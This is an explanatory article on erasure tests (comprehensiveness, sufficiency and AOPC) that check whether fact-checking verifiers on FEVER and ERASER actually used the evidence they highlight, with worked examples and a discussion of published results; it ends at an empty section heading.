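# Erasure tests of whether a fact-checking model used its evidence: comprehensiveness and sufficiency

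## What do erasure tests try to find out about a fact-checking model?

An erasure test checks an explanation that attributes a machine-learning model's output to some part of the input. The tester deletes that part, or everything except that part, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. In automated fact-checking, the model is a verifier, which takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to decide. Many verifiers also highlight a sentence or phrase as the basis of the verdict. Readers who see a correct verdict next to a relevant sentence will assume that the sentence produced the verdict, but often nothing in the system guarantees this. Two erasure scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, test that assumption.

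### The FEVER task

Much of this work uses one dataset, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which contains 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, by swapping one person, thing or relation for another, or by making them more general or more specific. Separately, annotators who knew the page but not the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

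When choosing evidence sentences, FEVER annotators had to consider whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to reject it. They were not supposed to use their own knowledge of the world. For example, if the only evidence is a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" should be labeled "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships. A FEVER verdict is therefore about whether a given text supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither, and a verifier that relies on some other source has not done the task, even when its answer is correct.

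Five annotators labelled the same sample of 7,506 claims and reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). To check the evidence, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia with no time limit. The experts' selections included 95% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had marked, but the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the evidence the experts selected.

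FEVER's main score credits a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the system also returns a complete set of annotated evidence sentences. The best baseline of Thorne and colleagues reached 31.87% on that score, and 50.91% when they scored only the verdict. The main score measures whether the verdict and the evidence are both correct, but a system can get both right without basing its verdict on the evidence.

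### A right verdict from an unread sentence

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) lists a FEVER pair in which the claim is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", the evidence is "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons", and the verdict is "refuted". A verifier could reach that verdict having learned only that claims containing "did not" tend to be false, and a separate highlighting tool could pick the evidence sentence because it shares the most words with the claim. Together they would get full marks under FEVER's scoring, even though neither checked whether the evidence contradicted the claim.

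A model can learn the shortcut from the data. Schuster and colleagues found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims are in refuted claims, probably because annotators used negation when they had to make a true claim false. When the researchers trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the claims alone, it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing one label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that the related model RoBERTa reached 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. Without the "not enough information" claims, which leaves two possible verdicts, these figures are 79.1% and 92.2%, so a model can get about four in five answers right on this version of the task without any evidence.

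Those models never saw evidence, so they show what a verifier could do without it. To test verifiers that do see evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and new evidence that reversed the facts. When the Magic Johnson claim is paired with "He played for the Giants and no other team", the correct verdict becomes "supported", even though the claim still contains "did not". A BERT verifier trained on claims with their evidence scored 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the newly written pairs, where random guessing would score 50%.

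Large language models can also reach a verdict without the evidence by using parametric knowledge, the facts they absorbed in training. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a sample of 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The model judged 81.0% correctly from the claim alone and 87.3% with the annotated evidence, a difference of four claims. The text it was given clearly affected its verdicts, though, because accuracy fell to 38.1% when the evidence came from a simple keyword search. Such accuracy figures show how well a verifier can do without evidence, but not whether it used the highlighted sentence on a particular claim. Testing that requires altering or removing the sentence.

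### Rationale, plausibility, faithfulness

The highlighted material is called a *rationale*. The term goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007). In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, they asked annotators of film reviews to mark the phrases that justified calling a review positive or negative. The term now covers any tokens (words or pieces of words) or sentences presented as the basis of an output, whether a person or a program chose them.

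Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two senses in which a rationale can be good. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. For a highlighted sentence, this usually means how well it agrees with what people would have marked. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The Lakers sentence is a highly plausible rationale but an entirely unfaithful one for the "did not" verifier.

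Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a highlight matching the annotators' sentences does not show that the model relied on those sentences. In their view, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Annotated answers do not help either, because they record what a model ought to look at. This objection matters most when a model goes wrong. A faithful rationale for the shortcut verifier would highlight the words "did not", which an annotator would judge to be poor evidence. Scoring by agreement with annotators would therefore rank that rationale below an unfaithful one that highlighted the sentences they chose.

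They add a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights revealed nothing about how the model reached its answers. They also don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some inputs, and they ask for measures of how faithful a method is rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

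### Where a rationale comes from

What an erasure test can reveal depends partly on who or what chose the rationale. FEVER's evidence sentences are a rationale chosen by human annotators, who had no particular verifier in mind. Deleting these sentences shows something about how the verifier behaves, but a poor result doesn't mean the annotators chose badly, because they weren't trying to describe a model.

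Some verifiers return a verdict along with the sentences they cite as evidence. This rationale looks trustworthy because it comes from the same system as the verdict. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FEVER. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open language model, accepts the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London and cites the sentence that supports it. When that sentence is removed, the model keeps its verdict and cites a different sentence that does not support the claim.

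Other rationales come from an *attribution method*, a procedure that gives every token an importance score, usually after the model has produced its verdict. The highest-scoring tokens become the rationale. Three kinds recur in the literature:

- **Attention weights** come from inside the network. At an attention layer the model computes a relevance score for each token, rescales the scores so that they add up to one, and blends the tokens' internal representations in those proportions. The proportions then double as importance scores.
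- **Gradients** measure how much the score for a verdict would move if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. Because this slope can flatten to almost nothing when a model is very confident, a refinement called integrated gradients averages it over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one.
- **LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a sealed box. It removes random sets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum over a limited number of words to imitate those outputs, giving most say to the versions closest to the original. The weights in the sum are the scores.

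These methods often disagree. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took a negative film review in which a model's attention fell heavily on the word "waste", and constructed a different set of weights that favoured "was". The prediction stayed the same to two decimal places. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a somewhat milder conclusion, that attention predicts importance, but noisily. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give one reason, which is that each token's representation may already contain information from its neighbours by the time a network computes attention. Researchers needed some other way to choose between several candidate highlights for one verdict, since human judgement had been ruled out.

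### The erasure assumption

Erasure tests assume that if a part of the input mattered to the output, removing it should change the output. If a tester removes the Lakers sentence and leaves the claim in place, a verifier that had used the sentence should lose confidence in "refuted" and ideally move to "not enough information". The shortcut verifier still returns "refuted", which shows that it didn't use the highlighted sentence. Comprehensiveness is the size of this drop in confidence. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps the rationale and deletes the rest of the evidence, and confidence should hold steady. The shortcut verifier does very well on sufficiency because no change to the evidence affects it, so a tester who looked only at that score would miss the problem.

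Erasure began as a training technique. Zaidan and colleagues made "contrast examples", copies of a review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and required their classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this requirement raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Later researchers used the same deletion to test whether existing models meet the requirement.

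Samek, Binder and colleagues used erasure to compare heatmaps for image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). A heatmap marks the regions of an image that the classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced small squares of the image with random pixels, starting with the square the heatmap ranked highest, and tracked how fast the classifier's score fell. A better heatmap should produce a steeper fall. On one of their three datasets, gradient-based heatmaps did worse than a random ordering of the squares, which would be hard to establish by eye.

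Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied erasure to text, scoring each word by how much the model's support for the correct label fell when they removed it. Some scores were negative. For example, removing the word "shame", which described the film's subject, increased a model's support for the correct label on a favourable review. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead use the label the model predicted, so they also apply when the model is wrong.

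The terms "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" come from Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They studied systems in which one network selects a few words, called the rationale, and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. Even though the second network receives nothing else, the rationale may not explain the label, because the choice of words can act as a code. For example, if the first network selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, the second can classify perfectly from words that explain nothing. Such a rationale can still meet the sufficiency condition, which requires it to predict the label as well as the full text does. Yu and colleagues therefore added comprehensiveness, which requires the remaining words to be markedly less useful for predicting the label.

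Yu and colleagues trained separate networks on the rationale and on the remaining text to measure how much information each carried. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that includes a version of FEVER, kept the names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" but turned the conditions into scores for a single, already trained model. This version of the test takes little compute, but its result depends on how that model's output changes when pieces of the text are missing.

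A model's reaction to losing part of its input is informative only if the parts are separable, so that removing one reveals its own contribution. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. It fails in FEVER because some claims need several sentences in combination and others have redundant evidence. The claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs one sentence to place the riots in Los Angeles County and another to give the county's rank, so neither has a contribution of its own to measure. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator added 34 evidence sentences, most of them film credits, and a verifier that uses them all need not change its output when one is removed.

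The model's response to what remains must also be meaningful. Zaidan and colleagues noticed that deleting a phrase can leave an ungrammatical sentence that a language-processing system handles strangely, and they suggested filling the gap with a neutral placeholder. They saw no clean solution for images. For example, if the rationale for reading a digit as "8" is the point where its lines cross, painting over that point in black or white creates new shapes for the model to respond to. More generally, Bastings and Filippova point out that a model's confidence may drop because an important word is gone or because the damaged input no longer resembles anything in the training data, and the drop looks the same in either case.

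## How are comprehensiveness and sufficiency computed for a verdict?

To compute both scores, a tester runs the same verifier on a claim three times: with all the evidence, with the rationale deleted, and with only the rationale. In each run, the verifier normally gives every possible verdict a probability, and these add up to one. The tester notes which verdict has the highest probability in the run with all the evidence, then looks up that verdict's probability in the other two runs.

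DeYoung and colleagues put this into two formulas. Call the input x, the rationale r and the model m. Let j be the verdict the model predicts from the full input, and m(x)ⱼ the probability it gives that verdict. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Both formulas measure a loss of confidence, so a good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In this notation, a high sufficiency score counts against the rationale, which often confuses readers at first.

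### One claim worked through

Take an invented claim, "The Tarn Bridge opened in 1931", with three sentences of evidence: "The Tarn Bridge crosses the river Orne. It opened to traffic in 1931. Engineers replaced its deck in 1968." The verifier returns "supported" and highlights the middle sentence. Suppose the three runs give these probabilities, with the claim present each time:

| Evidence shown | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
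|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Highlighted sentence deleted | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Highlighted sentence alone | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Both are good scores. The small loss on the highlighted sentence alone is probably because the bridge that "it" refers to is no longer mentioned.

After the deletion, the verifier's top verdict is "not enough information", at 0.50. The formula doesn't use that number because it keeps j fixed. Subtracting 0.50 from 0.95 would give 0.45, but this would compare confidence in one verdict with confidence in another.

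ERASER's version of FEVER has only supported and refuted claims, because DeYoung and colleagues removed the "not enough information" class. With two verdicts, if the probability of "supported" falls to 0.40, the probability of "refuted" must rise to 0.60, even though nothing in the remaining sentences contradicts the claim. The comprehensiveness score would still be 0.55.

Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the verifier's confidence in its verdict rises after the rationale is removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency, where confidence is higher with the rationale alone than with the full evidence, is less strange because the other sentences may have been a distraction.

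The verifier's starting confidence, c, limits how good the scores can be. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that comprehensiveness can't exceed c, so a verifier that starts at 0.60 can't reach 0.70 with any rationale. A lower starting confidence allows a better sufficiency score, however, because the best possible score is c − 1. That is −0.40 for this verifier and −0.05 for one that starts at 0.95. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels out the starting confidence. The result is the verifier's confidence on the rationale minus its confidence on the rest, which can't exceed 1. In the Tarn Bridge example, it is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

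### Sign conventions

Some researchers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. Hsia and colleagues negate it. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, count any negative loss as zero and then subtract the loss from 1. The table applies each convention to the Tarn Bridge example, first with a confidence of 0.90 on the rationale alone and then with 0.98, slightly above the 0.95 for the full evidence.

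| Convention | Sufficiency at 0.90 | Sufficiency at 0.98 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.05 | −0.03 | Lower |
| Carton and colleagues | 0.95 | 1.00 | Higher |
| Hsia and colleagues | −0.05 | 0.03 | Higher |

A sufficiency of 0.95 is thus nearly perfect in one paper and very poor in another. Carton and colleagues also clip comprehensiveness at zero, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1 but hides every case in which the verifier became more confident after losing text. They found that clipping made little practical difference on their six datasets. The sufficiency scores below use the ERASER sign convention, so lower is better.

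### From token scores to a rationale

Before the formulas can be applied, someone has to decide which text belongs to the rationale. An attribution method such as LIME only scores the tokens, so the tester must choose a cutoff for which ones to include.

DeYoung and colleagues set the cut-off at the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. FEVER documents in ERASER average 327 tokens, and people marked about a fifth of the text, so k is a few dozen tokens. Because k is the same for every claim, the selected tokens will include many irrelevant ones when one short sentence settles the claim, and will miss some of the evidence when it is long.

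DeYoung and colleagues also average over several cut-offs so that the result doesn't depend on a single one. They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn, measure the loss of confidence each time, and call the average the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC). The name comes from plotting confidence against the share of tokens deleted. The faster the curve falls, the larger the area above it.

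Suppose a verifier starts at 0.95 on a 300-token document, and an attribution method has ranked the tokens:

| Share deleted | Tokens deleted | Confidence left | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 150 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The drops add up to 1.32. The ERASER formula divides by the number of bins plus one, because its sum starts from the untouched document, so the AOPC comprehensiveness is 1.32 / 6 = 0.22. The zero in the first row and the small early deletions pull the average down, so the score looks low for a verifier that lost more than half its confidence. Even if the verifier had lost all its confidence at the first deletion, the score would be only 4.75 / 6, or about 0.79.

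Not everyone uses this average, so the same verifier and ranking can get different scores. The explanation-evaluation library ferret takes a plain mean over the cut-offs with no zero term, which would give 1.32 / 5 = 0.264. It also skips a cut-off that selects the same tokens as the one before. This avoids counting the same deletion twice in a short text, where 1% and 5% may both come to one token. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) leaves out the 1% level and averages the remaining four, which would give 1.30 / 4 = 0.325. It reports scores as percentages, so its tables would show 32.5.

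The starting term is a bigger problem for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness, where nothing is deleted and the term is always zero. DeYoung and colleagues say only that they define the AOPC version of sufficiency "analogously". If we apply the same formula literally, the first term is the loss of confidence when no tokens are kept. Suppose that loss is 0.60, and that keeping 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens gives losses of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. The AOPC sufficiency is then 1.62 / 6 = 0.27. Assuming the first term is zero would instead give 1.02 / 6 = 0.17, which would make the explanation look much better.

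AOPC scores a ranking of tokens, so the tokens deleted at 5% are always among those deleted at 10%. Hase and colleagues also test methods that search directly for the best set of tokens at each level. Those sets needn't overlap, so a search can score well at every level without producing a consistent ranking.

Computing both AOPC scores for a claim takes about a dozen runs of the verifier, while deleting each token separately would take more than 300 runs on an average FEVER document.

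### Two sentences that each settle the claim

Suppose we also give the verifier the sentence "A plaque on the bridge gives 1931 as its opening year" about the Tarn Bridge. Either this sentence or "It opened to traffic in 1931" is enough to support the claim. The verifier's confidence is 0.95 with both sentences, 0.94 with either one missing, and 0.35 with both missing.

If the rationale is the traffic sentence alone, its comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. The verifier may have used both sentences but needed only one, so this low score doesn't show that it ignored the traffic sentence. If the rationale contains both sentences, comprehensiveness rises to 0.60.

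DeYoung and colleagues introduce comprehensiveness as a check on whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction. A score of 0.01 is appropriate for that check, because the highlight leaves out the plaque, which the verifier could also use. The score is misleading only if a tester takes it as a measure of how much the verifier used the highlighted sentence.

Such claims are common. Thorne and colleagues report that annotators accepted more than one sentence as evidence for 31.75% of FEVER claims. Some of these claims need several sentences together, but the annotators also missed over a quarter of the evidence that experts found, so the source pages probably contain more redundant evidence than the labels show.

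### Two sentences that settle it only together

If the evidence is instead "The Tarn Bridge opened in the same year as the Orne Tunnel" and "The Orne Tunnel opened in 1931", neither sentence supports the claim on its own. Suppose confidence is 0.95 with both sentences and 0.40 with only one.

A rationale that consists of the bridge sentence gets a comprehensiveness of 0.55, which is good, and a sufficiency of 0.55, which is very poor. The tunnel sentence gets the same two scores. These scores can't be read as each sentence's share of the verdict, because they add up to 1.10, more than the verifier's total confidence. Deleting one sentence at a time counts a contribution twice when it depends on both sentences. It hardly counts a contribution that either sentence could make alone. In the plaque example, the individual drops added up to only 0.02, although deleting both sentences lowered the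 verifier's confidence by 0.60.

A FEVER example from Carton and colleagues shows how sufficiency can fail for this reason. The claim is that 1997 was the year *No Way Out* was released. The evidence names the album in one sentence and gives the release date in the next, which refers to the album only as "it". The human rationale left out the title, and the verifier's confidence fell by 0.995 when it was given only that rationale.

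Thorne and colleagues report that 16.82% of FEVER claims need several sentences in combination, and that 12.15% have evidence from more than one page. ERASER contains fewer such cases because DeYoung and colleagues dropped every claim with support in more than one document. This rule excludes the Rodney King claim, whose two sentences come from different pages. The percentages describe what a careful reader needs, and a verifier may need fewer or more sentences.

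In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use a toy model to show that the problem remains even with the best possible explanation. Their model has four inputs, all switched on, and outputs 1. In a redundant version, the output loses 0.7 only when both of the first two inputs are deleted, and the other 0.3 only when both of the last two are deleted. Deleting the inputs one at a time, in the order that gives the highest comprehensiveness, produces cumulative drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which average 0.6. In a joint version, deleting either of the first two inputs removes the 0.7, and deleting either of the last two removes the 0.3. The best order then produces drops of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.925.

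On sufficiency, where lower is better, the redundant model instead has the advantage, with a best possible score of 0.325 compared with 0.65 for the joint model. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order, so no attribution method could close the gaps between the models. They therefore rescale each score to the range possible for that model, which is one of several proposed ways to normalise erasure scores.

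When the evidence is short, a tester can run the verifier on every subset of its sentences to see whether two sentences are redundant or depend on each other. Three sentences have only eight subsets, including the empty one. An average FEVER document in ERASER has about 12 sentences, and 12 sentences have 4,096 subsets, so a tester would more likely test only single sentences and pairs.

Carton and colleagues use a method that takes less computation. They remove tokens from the rationale at random, in steps of 5%, and measure how quickly the scores get worse. If the rationale is redundant, the verifier's confidence on the shortened rationale stays high for some time, but comprehensiveness falls quickly, because each removed token returns to the text outside the rationale, where it may be enough to restore the verdict. If the tokens depend on each other, confidence on the rationale drops quickly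 and comprehensiveness falls slowly, since a few isolated tokens add little to the text outside it. For FEVER's human rationales, both fell quickly. According to the researchers' own key, this means that the rationales were brief and had little redundancy, although their discussion calls the pattern a sign of irrelevance.

### Reading the two scores together

Each combination of scores has an obvious interpretation and at least one other that the scores alone can't rule out.

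| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Obvious reading | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (good) | Low (good) | The rationale contains what the verifier used | The rationale is so long that it covers nearly everything |
| High (good) | High (bad) | The rationale matters but is incomplete | The verifier handles very short inputs badly |
| Low (bad) | Low (good) | Other evidence could replace the rationale | The verifier ignores the evidence altogether |
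| Low (bad) | High (bad) | The rationale misses what the verifier used | The verdict rests on many small cues, and the rationale has only a few |

The easiest way to get the desired result in the top row is to highlight the whole document as the rationale. Deleting the rationale then removes all the evidence, and keeping only the rationale removes nothing. Carton and colleagues mention this extreme case as a reason to check rationales for irrelevant tokens. Using a fixed k or a fixed set of percentages prevents it. Without such a limit, scores for rationales of very different lengths aren't comparable.

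Low scores on both measures fit both the plaque example and the verifier that outputs "refuted" whenever a claim contains "did not". The tester can distinguish the two cases by deleting all the evidence and running the verifier again. If confidence stays at 0.95, the verifier wasn't using the evidence for this claim. If confidence falls sharply, the verifier was using it, and other evidence could substitute for the highlighted sentence.

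The last row can underrate a good explanation. Edin and colleagues compare two simple models that add up four weighted inputs, so the true importance of each input is known. One model spreads its weights fairly evenly (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), while the other puts 0.7 on a single input. The correct explanation gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.50 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.35 for the second. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, and the scores differ because the second model relies on fewer inputs.

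### Tokens or sentences, probabilities or labels

FEVER's annotators marked whole sentences, while attribution methods rank tokens. Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, but deleting the top 10% of tokens may reduce "It opened to traffic in 1931" to "It to traffic in", and a verifier's confidence on such a fragment is hard to interpret. The tester also has to choose whether to delete the tokens or replace them with a mask token or a blank vector, because the choice can change the score. Sentence-level tests are coarser, however. If the verifier used only the number 1931, a sentence-level test would still give full credit to a highlight that included five words the verifier never used.

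A tester must also decide whether to measure probabilities, as ERASER does, or count how often the verdict changes. The two measures can disagree. If the probability of the original verdict falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict stays the same. A much smaller fall, from 0.52 to 0.45, changes the verdict if there are only two options. Measuring probabilities detects partial reliance on the evidence that counting changed verdicts would miss. But probabilities also depend on how the verifier represents confidence, and someone who sees only the final verdict may not care about a drop that leaves it unchanged.

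Accuracy on the shortened input is a third measure, which compares the new verdict with the correct one instead of the original one. Carton and colleagues tested the RoBERTa model on human rationales alone. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, its confidence fell by about 0.15 on average, yet its accuracy rose. On short film-review snippets, confidence fell by almost the same amount, but accuracy fell too. Accuracy can rise while confidence falls because a verifier that switches from a wrong verdict to the correct one gets a worse sufficiency score but a better accuracy score.

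### May the tester erase the claim?

Unlike most text classifiers, a verifier takes two texts as input, a document and a claim. DeYoung and colleagues join the two into one sequence, with a marker between them, before passing it to their BERT-based models. Their formulas refer only to an input and a rationale, and do not specify whether words in the claim can belong to the rationale.

In their FEVER tests, Hase and colleagues erase parts of the evidence but never the claim, because they reason that the claim carries critical information about how the model should process the document. The verifier therefore checks the same claim in every run.

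Carton and colleagues (2020) count the claim as part of the human rationale in FEVER. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) also treats it as always part of the rationale. This makes no difference to sufficiency, because the verifier should receive the claim when it is given the rationale alone. But it affects comprehensiveness, because under the 2020 paper's definitions the tester deletes every token in the rationale, including the claim, and keeps only the other tokens and the special markers. The verifier then has to give a verdict on some leftover evidence with no claim to check.

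The effect could be large for the verifiers that an erasure test should detect. Suppose the "did not" verifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90 for the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. If the tester deletes the evidence sentence and keeps the claim, confidence stays at 0.90 and comprehensiveness is zero, which is correct because the verifier never used the evidence. If the tester also deletes the claim, this removes the words "did not", and confidence might fall to 0.30. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.60, which would wrongly suggest that the evidence sentence mattered.

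Keeping the claim in place is therefore the better way to find out whether a verifier used its evidence. But the faithful rationale for the "did not" verifier is in the claim, and an attribution method gets no credit for finding those words if the test can't erase them. To compare attribution methods, a tester could score the claim's words in a separate test that leaves the evidence intact.

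## What did the first results on FEVER show?

DeYoung and colleagues published the first comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on FEVER when they released ERASER. Of the three attribution methods they tried, only LIME clearly beat a random ranking of the tokens, and attention did no better than chance. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from one small verifier of that period. But several later papers use the ERASER version of FEVER, and the changes DeYoung and colleagues made to the dataset affect how any erasure score on it can be interpreted.

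### A smaller FEVER with two verdicts

In ERASER, the verifier receives the claim together with one document that contains the evidence, whereas in the original FEVER task a system has to find its own evidence in Wikipedia. DeYoung and colleagues removed the multi-document and "not enough information" claims, which left 97,957 claims for training, 6,122 for validation and 6,111 for testing. The test claims come from FEVER's validation set, because using FEVER's test set would have compromised the search part of the original task.

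These claims share only 4,099 documents, and a training document has about 34 claims on average. DeYoung and colleagues kept each document in only one of the three sets so that a verifier wouldn't be tested on a page that appeared dozens of times in its training data. They put the pages behind Schuster and colleagues' reversed-fact pairs in the validation set, which keeps them out of training.

People marked about a fifth of the text as evidence, so an erasure test at the 20% cut-off deletes about the same amount. At the 50% cut-off, it deletes more than twice as much.

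To check the human rationales, members of the ERASER team marked evidence themselves and compared it with FEVER's existing labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.854, the highest for any dataset in the benchmark, but they checked only 24 documents, compared with 9,807 for e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are complete, because two people who both stop after the first convincing sentence can agree perfectly and miss the same evidence.

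DeYoung and colleagues class FEVER's rationales as more or less comprehensive by default, meaning that people marked all the supporting evidence. Carton and colleagues expect the opposite, because each FEVER rationale in their data is one continuous passage that may not cover everything relevant. In FEVER's own quality check, ordinary annotators missed much of the experts' evidence, which supports Carton and colleagues' view. Incomplete labels distort the agreement scores. A highlight that contains only the marked sentence gets full recall even if it misses other good evidence, and a highlight that adds an equally good unmarked sentence loses precision.

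### No verdict for missing evidence

When a tester deletes the deciding evidence, a verifier with only two verdicts must still divide its confidence between "supported" and "refuted". The split depends on what the verifier learned to predict when the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

Suppose a verifier without useful evidence gives "refuted" a probability of 0.80 whenever the claim contains "did not". On one such claim, the evidence raises this to 0.95. Deleting the evidence brings it back to 0.80, so comprehensiveness is 0.15. On another such claim, the evidence raises "supported" to 0.95. Deleting it lowers "supported" to 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. The verifier used the evidence in both cases, but the second rationale scores five times as high because it reversed the verdict the verifier gives without evidence. If a third verdict were available, a well-trained verifier could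 switch to "not enough information" in both cases when the evidence is deleted.

This reliance on the claim alone can be strong on ERASER's FEVER. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT verifier on claims with their documents. When they tested it on the claims alone, accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 75.7%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the verdict stays the same whenever both runs are right or both are wrong, so roughly 65% to 86% of verdicts must have stayed the same without any evidence. An erasure test that counts changed verdicts will therefore find few on such a verifier, however good the rationale is.

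### The 2020 scores

The ERASER verifier uses BERT to represent each token and then an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order, to handle documents longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens. An attention layer combines the results into a single vector, from which the verifier predicts the verdict. Its F1 score for verdicts was 0.870. Only the ranking of the tokens differs between the rows of the table below. The two erasure scores are AOPC averages over the five cut-offs.

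| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is high when the tokens that people marked rank near the top. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of tokens that people marked.

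Attention matches the random ranking on sufficiency and beats it by 0.003 on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the random scores over ten runs but give no measure of spread, so there is no reason to treat that difference as real. On FEVER, attention scored slightly below random for agreement with human rationales, contrary to their remark that it agrees better than the other methods do. On film reviews it scored 0.417, well above the random 0.259.

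A likely reason for attention's poor result is that the verifier applies attention weights to the output of the LSTM, not to the words themselves. By that stage, both BERT and the LSTM have mixed information between tokens, as Bastings and Filippova describe. In the Tarn Bridge example, the information that the bridge opened in 1931 could be stored at the position of the full stop. A large weight on the full stop would then accurately describe the attention layer, but deleting the full stop would change very little. Attention weights also have no sign, so a word can receive a large weight even if it counted against the verdict.

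LIME ranks words by removing them, so it is fitted to almost the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures, while attention and gradients are calculated from the intact text. LIME's result is still meaningful, because the verifier does lose confidence when those words are removed. But if the verifier's output changes in odd ways on broken sentences, LIME will give high ranks to the words whose removal causes those changes, which will raise its comprehensiveness score. Explanations found by searching directly for the best-scoring deletions have an even greater advantage. The scores of 0.212 and 0.059 therefore don't show that LIME is more than three times as faithful as gradients.

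LIME also had the best agreement with people on FEVER. Measuring agreement doesn't involve deleting anything, so this gives LIME's ranking some independent support, although not much. On film reviews, LIME again had the best comprehensiveness but the worst agreement with people of the three methods.

Keeping only random tokens lowered the verifier's confidence by just 0.122 on average, although four of the five cut-offs keep a fifth of the tokens or less and the smallest keeps about three tokens. The same figure is 0.330 for film reviews and 0.487 for e-SNLI. FEVER has the smallest loss of the four datasets on which DeYoung and colleagues describe random removal as particularly damaging. The verifier may be relying mostly on the claim, as Atanasova and colleagues' results also suggest. LIME's sufficiency of 0.014 is less impressive than it looks, because a random ranking already gets 0.122.

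### Models that select text before predicting

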